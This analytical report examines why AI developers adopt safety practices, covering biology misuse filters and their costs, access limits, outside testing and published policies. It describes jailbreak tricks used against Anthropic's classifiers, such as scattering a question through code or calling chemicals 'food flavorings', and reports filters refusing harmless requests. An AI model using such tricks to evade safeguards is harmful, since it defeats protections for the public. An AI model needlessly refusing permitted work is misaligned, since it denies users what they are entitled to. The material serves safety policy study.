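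The study measured only emissions, so any reduction in accidents would not appear in its results. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, making them look dirtier than they were. Even so, the results fit the prediction that organisations will formally adopt an expected practice but neglect to carry it out. King and Lenox describe membership as a possible "smoke screen", because it makes careful and careless companies look alike to outsiders.

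The nuclear industry's inspection body, by contrast, twice gave its findings to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, and need clear and impartial checks on compliance.

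### How far this applies to AI developers

AI developers have the surgeons' problem in an extreme form. When a filter blocks requests, the developer can't tell how many would have led to an attack. If such attacks are very rare, a company without a filter could go years without seeing any harm from its choice. So developers may undervalue a safeguard regardless of its cost.

AI safety frameworks also share the weak monitoring of the Responsible Care codes. Each company sets its own thresholds and largely judges for itself whether it has met them. King and Lenox could do their study only because American law required chemical plants to report their emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

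Ignorance of useful practices, which held back the Indian firms, is less likely to hold back AI companies, because there are only a handful of them and they read each other's publications and hire each other's staff. They could still doubt that a practice they know about would benefit them.

The small number of AI developers also changes their incentives. When one of 1,500 chemical companies adopts a practice, the others barely notice, but each AI developer has only eight rivals. King and Lenox also cite the economist Mancur Olson's argument that in a small group, one or two members are more likely to value a shared benefit enough to pay more than their share of it. A leading AI developer might do this to protect the industry's reputation. If so, costly practices should spread more easily in AI than the chemical industry's experience suggests.

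But with so few companies, the effect of cost is very hard to measure. Suppose doubling the cost of a practice lowers adoption from 50% to 44%, roughly as in the energy study. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with the usual statistical test, a researcher would need about 1,100 decisions on cheaper practices and 1,100 on more expensive ones. Detecting a fall from 50% to 30% would still take about 90 of each. Nine developers choosing whether to adopt 20 practices would probably provide too little data even for that. They make 180 decisions only if every practice is relevant to every developer, and those decisions aren't independent, because the developers influence one another.

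AI also changes faster. Anderson and Newell counted a project as adopted only if the plant carried it out within two years of the visit, which is reasonable for a boiler or lights. In AI, a safeguard can become far cheaper and a model far more dangerous in that time, so a developer that first rejected a safeguard may have good reason to adopt it later.

Finally, AI developers differ in ways that are hard to adjust for. King and Lenox could compare a paint factory with other paint factories of the same size. No such group exists for a company that gives away its model weights, or for one that earns most of its money from advertising. The energy projects were also unusual because the plant received nearly all of the measured savings. Most of the benefit of a filter against weapons-related misuse goes to people outside the company, so AI developers will probably adopt such safeguards less readily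 than factories adopted energy projects with the same cost and total benefit.

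## Case histories of costly safeguards that rivals adopted

The factories in the energy study adopted many expensive projects, though at a lower rate than cheap ones. AI developers have also adopted some expensive safeguards. Between May and August 2025, four competitors added stronger misuse safeguards to their most capable models. At the time, the best-documented filter of this kind increased the computing needed to run a model by nearly a quarter.

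### Biology safeguards in 2025

Anthropic went first, applying AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its safety framework requires stronger protections as models become more dangerous. All its earlier models had operated at ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

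Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model on some weapons-related tests, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tested before. Anthropic therefore could not rule out that Opus 4 needed the stronger protections. It had also decided beforehand to install the protections early, because it wanted to be ready before they became compulsory and expected to keep improving the first version. Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time and left it at ASL-2.

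Anthropic deployed Opus 4 with classifiers that checked each conversation as it happened, at first only for biological weapons. It also reviewed conversations afterwards with slower but more accurate systems, paid outside researchers to report universal jailbreaks, and worked with specialist firms that look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. Organisations it had vetted could get exemptions from some of the blocking.

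ASL-3 covers theft of the model as well as misuse. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because weights are very large files, a thief would need a long time to copy them, and the company would have a better chance of noticing.

A few weeks later, on 18 June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) described its plans for adding safeguards as its models became more capable. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of the o3 model to reach the "High" risk level in OpenAI's framework.

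OpenAI first treated a model this way with ChatGPT agent, which was released on 17 July and can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and calls the decision precautionary. Fortune (2025) quoted a researcher who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such protections.

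OpenAI's filter first uses a fast classifier to check whether the content relates to biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model decides where the answer falls in a detailed list of biological threats and whether the user may see it. The filter covered all of the agent's traffic, including its exchanges with outside tools. OpenAI also banned users who tried to get help with biological weapons, and in extreme cases might report them to the police. In August, OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same High rating, according to its *GPT-5 System Card*.

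Google DeepMind followed on 1 August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that works on several lines of thought at once. The company's framework sets an alert threshold below the level at which a model becomes dangerous, to give the company some warning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) puts the model at the alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction, mainly because of findings from eight internal and seven external experts who tried out attack scenarios with it. The company had not yet decided whether the model had reached the dangerous level. It blocked dangerous answers, used an automated system to send suspicious conversations to human reviewers, and could disable the accounts of people who misused the model.

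xAI released Grok 4 in July but did not announce until August that the model might have dangerous biological capabilities and needed safeguards. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, set out the sequence for all four companies. He noted that xAI mentioned filters against biological and chemical weapons without explaining what they were. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published in September, reports that the company's next model answered none of the harmful requests in a test of refusals, and at most 1% of them when testers added a jailbreak. Those figures describe the model's own refusals, so they reveal little about the filters.

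The rivals adopted the filters more fully than the protections against theft. Stein-Perlman thought current models needed the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal groups. Google DeepMind reported that it met the second level. OpenAI did not specify which attackers it could keep out, and Stein-Perlman found xAI's assurances very implausible.

### The practice in 2026

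By June 2026, Meta had joined the four. The Future of Life Institute collected what each of the nine developers had published about the biological and chemical risks of its flagship model.

| Developer | Model | Published finding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Needs protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | High risk, but below the top level, Critical |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below the alert threshold |
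| Meta | Muse Spark | High risk without safeguards, moderate or lower with them |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | Test results, but no risk level |
| DeepSeek | V4 | None |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | None |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Max | None |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | None |

Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would contribute substantially to an attack if released without safeguards. OpenAI also continued the practice with a specialised science model, which it rated High in *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*.

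Oddly, Google DeepMind's 2025 model had reached the alert threshold, but the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. The company judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro could give accurate and usable information, but not complete enough instructions for the critical stages of an attack. Applying these thresholds depends a good deal on expert judgement.

Five of the nine developers had therefore adopted heightened safeguards for biology, at least in name. Three of the other four, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, release the weights of their best models, so they cannot filter all use of them. Of the six developers that could, five adopted the safeguards. The exception is Alibaba, which does not release the weights of its best model and has announced nothing similar. It has not published tests showing whether the model needs such safeguards, so it may lack them because of their cost, because the model is harmless or because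 the company is not interested.

### What the filters cost

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on inference (running finished models for users). Filtering all its traffic with Sharma and colleagues' original design, which needs 23.7% more computing, would cost $237 million a year. The version Anthropic published a year later adds about 1%, or $10 million.

The companies that installed filters in 2025 probably paid less than 23.7% of their total inference bills for them, because each began with one model or product. Anthropic guarded Opus 4 but not Sonnet 4, OpenAI started with ChatGPT agent, and Google DeepMind added its new protections to Deep Think. If the guarded model accounts for a quarter of the hypothetical developer's spending, the early filter costs about $59 million. Starting small also let each company find problems before extending the filter. Rogers called this trialability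 and thought it helps an innovation spread.

Nobody outside these companies knows what their safeguards cost them. Anthropic expected only "moderate" extra computing for the version it installed with Opus 4, and gave no percentage. The other three did not say how much extra computing theirs needed when they announced them. The companies clearly had other expenses. OpenAI's safeguards built on more than a year of work with specialists in biosecurity and virology, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay people to review suspicious conversations. Rewards for finding jailbreaks are small by comparison. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find one that worked on all five of its test questions.

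Filters also annoy customers. The original filter refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests, which would mean 380,000 needless refusals a day for a service with 100 million daily requests. Kaj Sotala described a possible example in a comment on Stein-Perlman's article. Sotala had asked Claude Opus how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets, and the answer stopped in the middle of a sentence. Because that sentence mentioned "biological monitoring" and "enhanced", Sotala guessed that the filter had reacted to the setting's genetically engineered catboys and catgirls.

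Google DeepMind reported a similar problem. Deep Think scored 9.9% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on a measure of following instructions while remaining safe, and it sometimes refused harmless requests. But that score reflects every kind of safety training and filtering, so it does not show how much of the drop came from the biology safeguards.

### How Anthropic made its filter cheaper

Cunningham and colleagues compared several versions of the 2026 filter. The table gives computing use relative to the older design, which is set at 100. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

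| Version | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses per million attack attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Attackers learned to scatter the pieces of a dangerous question through computer code and have the model put them together. They also told the model to call chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the question. Anthropic first replaced the filter's two classifiers with a single one that reads the answer together with the question. This was harder to fool but needed 50% more computing.

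The next version ran a small classifier on all traffic and a larger one only on the roughly 10% that the small one flagged. The small classifier could be overcautious because a false alarm led to a second check instead of a refusal. Computing fell by a factor of 5.4. Much of this reduction came from better technology, since updating the larger classifier alone cut computing by a factor of three. The two-stage design and other improvements account for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

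The small classifier still accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost, because it read every conversation. Anthropic replaced it with a linear probe, which reuses work that the main model has already done. As the model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the conversation is harmful:

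p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. During training, Anthropic averaged the totals over 16 tokens at a time so that a single alarming word would not be enough to trigger the probe. It also weighted the training toward the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, because a dangerous conversation can begin innocently and the probe would otherwise learn to treat harmless openings as signs of harm.

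A probe needs very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe on an open Google model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

In the final version, the probe watches all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The system then combines their scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%, and blocks the answer if the result is too high. Removing the small classifier's 77% share from a cost of 27.8 leaves about 6.4. Sending 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier instead of 10% reduces that to about 3.5, as in the table. If the older design added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the new one adds about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added cost at roughly 1% for Opus 4's traffic.

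Anthropic does not seem to have saved money by weakening the filter. The attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the oldest version and two, five and one in the three newer ones. Those numbers are too small to rank the newer versions, but there is no sign in them that the cheapest is the worst.

Anthropic compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the original 0.38%, a fall of 87%. But later tuning had already cut the older design's rate to 0.073% of ordinary requests, so most of the improvement came before the probe.

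### Adoption came before the cheap version

The low cost of the 2026 filter cannot explain why developers adopted filters in 2025. All four had announced their safeguards by the end of August, and Anthropic did not try the 1% version on real traffic until December, when it only measured what the filter would have blocked.

Adoption probably did more to lower the cost than the low cost did to encourage adoption. A company that already filters all its traffic has a strong reason to make the filter cheaper. In the example above, doing so saves $227 million a year, enough to pay for a large research team. Running a filter also gives a developer real traffic on which to measure false alarms, and a steady supply of attacks from people seeking the reward for a jailbreak.

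Research on cheaper filters started soon after the first paper. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested probes on an older Claude model and gave a simple rule for the cost of a two-stage filter:

total cost = C₁ + f × C₂

By one estimate, a large separate classifier would add about 25% to the computing needed for the main model, and a probe would add about 0.1%. If the probe screens traffic first and passes 5.5% of harmless traffic on to the classifier, the two together add 0.1 + 0.055 × 25, or about 1.5%. Anyone who knew of such results in 2025 could have expected filters to need much less computing in future, although nobody had yet tested these probes against people trying to defeat them.

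A defender of the cost claim could also reply that some rivals never faced the 23.7% overhead. OpenAI's filter already had two stages in July 2025. Most people do not ask an AI agent about biology, so the compute-heavy reasoning model would have run rarely, and the filter may have added only a few percent. Cunningham and colleagues cite it among earlier two-stage systems and note that its first stage checks for a topic, while theirs checks for attempts to break the safeguards.

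The 2025 filters are therefore a weaker counterexample to the cost claim than the 23.7% figure suggests. Only Anthropic had published a high computing overhead before it adopted filters, and even Anthropic limited its filter to one model. Cost seems to have affected how widely the companies used filters more than whether they adopted them.

### Restricting access to models that can hack

In 2026, developers had to decide how to handle models that were very good at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic's Claude Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. The Future of Life Institute reports that it could also write programs to exploit them, in some cases for less than $50 a run.

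Anthropic gave only trusted organisations access to Mythos. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a version with safeguards, to the public, while continuing to offer Mythos privately. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that a US government order soon led Anthropic to suspend both models, and that Fable 5 returned on 1 July. It also reports that on 26 June OpenAI gave a small group of partners early access to GPT-5.6 and delayed its general release.

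Limiting access to a model can cost more than filtering. Suppose a new model would earn $100 million a month if anyone could use it, but only $10 million if access were limited to trusted customers. Restricting access for three months would then cost the developer $270 million, more than a full year of the original classifier in the earlier example. The actual loss would be smaller, since many customers would keep paying for the company's older models while they waited.

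Two leading competitors adopted a very expensive practice within a few months of each other, but OpenAI did so because the government asked. OpenAI called its limited preview a short-term step and did not want this kind of government access process to become the normal way to release models. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is better evidence that a developer will accept such a cost voluntarily. There is no good evidence yet that a rival will do the same without government pressure.

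Less drastic measures against hacking have spread further. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cybersecurity as well as biology, and gave it several layers of safeguards. Anthropic experimented with training Claude Opus 4.7 to be less capable at hacking. Google DeepMind had already added protections in 2025, after Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its alert threshold for cyberattacks. Meta rated the risk from Muse Spark as moderate, xAI published test results without a risk level, and the other four developers published no assessment of the risk. For most of the nine, it is therefore impossible to tell whether they declined to restrict access or had no model that needed it.

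### Testing by outsiders before release

By June 2026, four of the nine developers had reported letting outside specialists examine their flagship models before release.

| Developer | Some of the outside testers | What they examined |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | Hacking, and behaviour that might show the model pursuing goals of its own |
| OpenAI | US and UK government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular | Hacking, biology, deception |
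| Google DeepMind | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, loss of control |
| Meta | Apollo Research, Irregular, Scale AI, Handshake AI | Hacking, deception, resistance to jailbreaks |

Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside tests. xAI specifies none in its system card, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral have not mentioned any publicly. The other four might have had their models tested privately, but a company that pays for outside testing has little reason to hide it.

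The main burdens of outside testing are time, money and exposure. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the longest any outside tester had continuous access was between two and three weeks. This need not delay a release if the developer runs its own tests at the same time. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and Google DeepMind pays for testers' time. Both companies also have to let outsiders use the model without some of its safeguards, because testers can learn little about what a model can do if it refuses every question.

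Bad results could also embarrass a developer or force it to postpone a launch. The developers have limited this risk by keeping some control over what the testers publish. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the final say over what appears in their own system cards. OpenAI's testers need the company's approval to publish results from before a model's release, but not results from tests they run afterward. Anthropic lets testers publish independently, but may first review and redact their findings.

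OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after many of its staff were using the model, whereas Meta completed its tests of Muse Spark before wide internal use. Outside testing before public release can therefore come too late to catch dangers from internal use. None of the nine companies reported hiring independent experts to check whether its own tests of dangerous capabilities were sound.

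Cost is a poor explanation for why some companies use outside testers and others don't. Unlike filters, outside testing is an option for every developer. It is arguably most useful for those that release weights, because they cannot take back a dangerous model. Two or three weeks of testing would be a small expense for Alibaba or for xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Other differences between the companies must matter more, perhaps including whether they are subject to the European and American rules that now cover outside testing.

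The four companies also use many of the same testers. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. An organisation that has developed tests for one customer can probably adapt them for the next at lower cost. The practice may spread partly because these organisations sell it.

### Copying or common cause

Four companies announced biology safeguards within about three months of each other. If each had independently picked a random date in a two-year period, the chance of all four falling within three months would be about 0.7% (4r³ − 3r⁴, where r = 3/24). Something almost certainly linked their decisions, but the dates alone do not show what. The rivals may have copied Anthropic, or their models may have reached the same level of danger at about the same time.

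There is good evidence for a common cause. OpenAI had begun working on biological risks more than a year before July 2025, well before Anthropic activated ASL-3. Google DeepMind had published its framework in May 2024. It would be hard to test models with experts, build a filter and train people to review conversations in the two months between Anthropic's launch and OpenAI's. The designs also differed. OpenAI had a topic filter followed by a reasoning model, while Anthropic had trained its classifiers on artificial examples of harmful and harmless conversations.

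The companies also seem to respond to what a particular model can do. Anthropic released two models together and gave ASL-3 protections to the more capable one but not to Sonnet 4. Meta announced its safeguards when it judged that Muse Spark needed them. Cost could also explain Anthropic's choice, because leaving Sonnet 4 unfiltered would have saved money, and a filter of a given size adds proportionally more to the cost of a smaller model. But Anthropic's stated reason was that Sonnet 4 did not approach the level of concern.

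But a common level of danger does not fully explain the timing. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* points out that the agent performed similarly on OpenAI's tests to earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had not rated High. The agent's ability to browse and use tools might have made it more dangerous in practice, but its test scores alone did not justify a new decision. Stein-Perlman had also argued that the companies' earlier tests did not support their assurances that previous models were safe. If he is right, some models may have reached the dangerous level before anyone announced it.

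In the summer of 2025, developers may have become more willing to act without proof of danger. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the new protections. OpenAI had no definitive evidence about ChatGPT agent, and Google DeepMind wanted more study of Deep Think, but both installed safeguards as a precaution. All three had the same difficulty measuring danger, so they could have reached this position separately. But once one leading developer has publicly adopted safeguards because of uncertainty, it is harder for a competitor to cite uncertainty as a reason to go without them. xAI looks most like a follower, because it announced that Grok 4 needed safeguards only after releasing it.

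Some of the similarity may come from shared advisers. Anthropic consulted SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, on how an attacker might use its model. OpenAI and Meta used SecureBio too, and Google DeepMind tested Deep Think on SecureBio's questions about virology. Anthropic also attended a meeting of experts organised by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Shared consultants also helped to make American television stations alike.

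The other companies probably did most of their copying earlier, when they followed Anthropic in writing frameworks that promised stronger protections for models that reached a dangerous level. The promises cost little at the time, because no model had reached that level and nobody knew what the safeguards would cost. When the models improved in 2025, the companies had to pay for the safeguards or publicly explain why they would not.

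The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind allowed weaker safeguards if rivals had none, which left the companies some room to refuse. When Anthropic installed its filter, it could not be sure that anyone would follow. By the time xAI announced its own, three of xAI's main competitors already had one. Under the adoption rule, each new adopter had less business to lose than the one before, which would have encouraged the later companies to add a filter even if they first considered one because of their own models.

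## Audits of cheap practices that many developers never took up

Outside researchers have checked several times what developers publish, and most developers had not published most of the documents the researchers looked for. Publishing a document doesn't delay a model or turn away customers, and it needs almost no computing, so the direct cost c and the competitive loss L in the adoption rule are both close to zero. If cost decided which practices spread, more developers should have published these documents than adopted safeguards against biological misuse, which five of the nine developers have.

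### What nine developers had published

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence for its summer 2026 index until 3 June. Its staff read public documents and sent each of the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades depend on the experts' judgement, but the index also records whether each developer has published certain documents.

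| Developer | Whistleblower policy | System prompts | Behaviour specification | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | No | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | Promised | Yes |
| Mistral | No | No | No | Promised in 2024 |
| Z.ai | No | No | No | Promised in 2024 |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | No |
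| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |

The nine companies had published 11 of a possible 36 documents, or 31%. Whistleblower policies, system prompts and behaviour specifications had two adopters each, fewer than half as many as the biology safeguards. The three Chinese companies may be a special case, because they work under binding national rules and public self-regulation is less customary in China. Excluding them raises the share to 46%, but those three kinds of document still have only two adopters each among the remaining six companies.

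Adoption varied more by developer than by practice. Anthropic had published all four documents and four other developers had published none, although publishing a web page costs each of them about the same.

The institute counts a whistleblower policy as public only if anyone can read all of it without logging in. The policy also has to set out who can use it, what they can report and how the company will investigate. Several of the seven developers without a public policy appear to have a private one. Mistral says it has a formal policy, and Meta's code of conduct refers to one that outsiders cannot obtain. These companies would only need to post a document they have already written.

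Google is the clearest example, because it had already written a policy about as good as the two public ones but kept it private. The institute also scored the quality of each company's policy on 29 points, such as whether staff can report anonymously, using the companies' survey answers as well as public documents. Google averaged 5.6 out of 10, between Anthropic (5.7) and OpenAI (5.4).

No developer earned points for measuring how well its whistleblowing system works or for having an outsider certify it. Other large companies, such as Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens, publish yearly statistics on whistleblowing.

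The Future of Life Institute's earlier index, from July 2025, allows a rough test of whether cost decides which practices spread. Only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy by then, and it did so after press reports about its restrictive exit agreements. The institute urged Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish theirs, and listed this among the improvements that would take "relatively modest effort". By the following June, only Anthropic had done so. The other three had not, even though the recommendation was public, named them and asked for little effort.

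Anthropic has published the system prompts for its website and apps since August 2024, and by June 2026 it had listed 25 updates covering 13 models. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that the published text leaves out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. The text also does not cover the service through which other companies build on Claude. xAI began publishing its prompts after two incidents in which someone changed Grok's prompt without permission. It had last updated them in December 2025, and they covered Grok 3 and Grok 4 but not its flagship model, Grok 4.1. Posting a prompt once takes almost no work, but keeping the page current takes a little continuing effort.

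Behaviour specifications take more work. Anthropic's first, from 2023, was a list of 58 principles in about 1,200 words. In January 2026 the company replaced it with a document that focuses on the values and judgement it wants Claude to have, and ranks Claude's priorities for when they conflict. OpenAI released six versions of its Model Spec between May 2024 and December 2025. Meta has promised a specification that covers honesty, following instructions, refusals and accepting shutdown, and tests of how well its models follow it.

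The safety framework is probably the hardest of the four documents to write, yet it is the one that most developers have published. This may be partly because governments asked for it at the Seoul summit, though Mistral and Z.ai had still not kept the promises they made there.

These counts date from 3 June 2026, so they miss anything a developer has posted since.

### Good practices that few companies copied

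A published framework can still leave out a great deal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. The twelve are the five developers in the table that have a framework, plus Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA and four smaller companies.

The researchers scored each company from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a higher score to a promise that a company "will" do something than to a statement that it "may consider" doing it. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, for a version of its framework that it has since replaced. Cohere, a Canadian company, had the lowest, 8%, and the median was 18%.

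Scores are this low partly because the researchers deliberately set a very demanding standard, above current practice. They therefore also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the highest score that any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion and combining these using the usual weights. The peer ceiling was 54%, so a typical company could triple its score by copying promises that other AI companies have already published.

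A typical company could close the gap between the median and the peer ceiling by copying from other companies' frameworks. The rest of the shortfall, from the ceiling to 100%, is what no company has yet put in its framework.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling | Could copy (points) | Nobody has (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% | 55 | 25 |
| Treating risks (safeguards and security) | 21% | 54% | 33 | 46 |
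| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 | 53 |
| Analysing risks (limits and measurements) | 17% | 39% | 22 | 61 |

Governance is the area where AI developers have the most existing practices left to adopt. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, internal auditors and board committees that oversee risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance is an adoption problem, meaning that good methods exist but companies do not use them. Risk analysis may instead be an innovation problem, because nobody yet knows how to do it well. For example, it is hard to set a measurable limit on the acceptable risk from an AI model when researchers cannot reliably estimate that risk.

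The distinction matters for policy because research can help with an innovation problem by producing methods that companies can use, but it does little for an adoption problem, where the methods already exist. Making those methods slightly cheaper may not help either if companies have some other reason to avoid them.

The governance scores show many practices that one company has and most lack. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for its committee of executives that manages AI risk, but the median score for such a committee was zero. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for carrying out its framework, while eight companies scored zero. NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. Seven of the twelve frameworks do not mention internal audits of AI risk. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all scored below the median for governance.

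Money is unlikely to be the obstacle to appointing a risk officer. If a risk officer with a small staff costs $5 million a year, that is about 2% of the $237 million that the original biology filter would have cost the hypothetical developer in the earlier example. But a risk officer who can stop a launch takes some power from the chief executive. OpenAI's framework leaves all final decisions to the company's leadership, including whether to accept any risk that remains after safeguards.

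The size of the governance gap may be somewhat misleading. The ceiling uses the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, so scoring errors push it up. Even if all twelve frameworks were identical, small chance differences in scoring would put the highest score above the median. Of the 65 highest scores, 16 came from companies outside the group that builds the most capable models. A company whose models are not very dangerous can promise a great deal because it may never have to act on the promise. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, so G42's high scores on SaferAI's criteria are less surprising.

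Even when every company scores low on a practice, it may not need to be invented. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside testers write their reports without interference, and all scored zero for it, although such a promise requires no new science. Only three scored above zero for promising to look for unknown kinds of risk, and none scored more than 10%. Yet researchers have published methods for this, and an early version of OpenAI's framework included a team effort to find new risks. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect a failure to adopt practices rather than a need to invent them, perhaps because no company wants to go first.

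### Pledges to the White House

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the US government, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and checked them against what the companies had published by the end of 2024. On average, companies had public evidence for 53% of the items. OpenAI had it for 25 of the 30 and Apple for four.

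All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, and fifteen described uses they did not allow. But OpenAI, which scored highest overall, got no credit for reporting its model's limitations. Describing weaknesses takes about as much writing as describing strengths, but only the strengths help sell the product. This fits the idea that developers adopt a cheap practice when they gain something from it.

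One of the commitments was to protect model weights from theft, which is far more expensive than publishing a document. Companies averaged 17% on it, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but its scores for each company rule that out.) Since security is costly and hidden, most of the theories would predict low adoption. However, a low score may also mean that a company has good security but says little about it to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues think companies could say more without endangering themselves, because at least one company had disclosed something on every item.

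Companies scored an average of 92% for watermarking or otherwise labeling AI-generated pictures and sound. But half of them did not make models that produce pictures or sound, and most of these got full marks because they had nothing to label. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%. Scoring companies on a practice that does not apply to them can therefore make adoption look too high as well as too low.

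The study cannot show whether the pledges changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed two months later scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories were already doing more of what the commitments asked for.

### Protection for people who report flaws

Another White House commitment was to encourage outsiders to report flaws, mainly by offering rewards. Companies averaged 34% on this commitment, and eight had no public evidence of meeting it. This is surprising because a reward scheme works only if people know about it, which gives a company a strong reason to publicise it.

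Outside researchers also need legal protection. A researcher who tests whether a model will help with an attack may break the company's terms of use, and could lose access or face a lawsuit. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to punish people who test its models in good faith and report what they find. Wang and colleagues cite work by Shayne Longpre and others, who found that companies' policies on such research were unclear and uneven, and argued that this discouraged people from reporting flaws.

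A safe harbour might take a paragraph in the terms of use, while a reward scheme needs a budget and staff to read the reports. But companies may worry that attackers will claim to be researchers when caught. It is hard to tell how much this worry matters, because the 34% average measures reward schemes, not how many companies offer safe harbours.

### Disclosure about models

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators, including what they disclose about training data, computing, safety tests and how people use their models. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

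The fall from 58 to 41 is a poor measure of how much more secretive companies became in one year, because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. In 2024 all the companies prepared reports for the index, which let them disclose things they had never published. In 2025 six did not, including Anthropic and Mistral, so the researchers collected the information themselves. But some companies did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

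Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a very high one. In the adoption rule, b would then fall after the first few disclosures, because a company that has published enough to avoid embarrassment gains little from the next document, even if it is free.

IBM's score of 95 shows that at least one company can afford to disclose almost everything on the list, but not that every company could do so at the same cost. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and a company competing to have the most capable model may lose more by describing how it trained one.

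A system card takes little extra work if a company has already run the tests it describes. Most large developers publish one with each major model, but xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without one, although it had promised to share its test results. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4 exceeded the limits on hacking ability in an early draft of xAI's framework. The final version, published that August, no longer contained those limits. A card with the test results would have let readers compare them with the draft.

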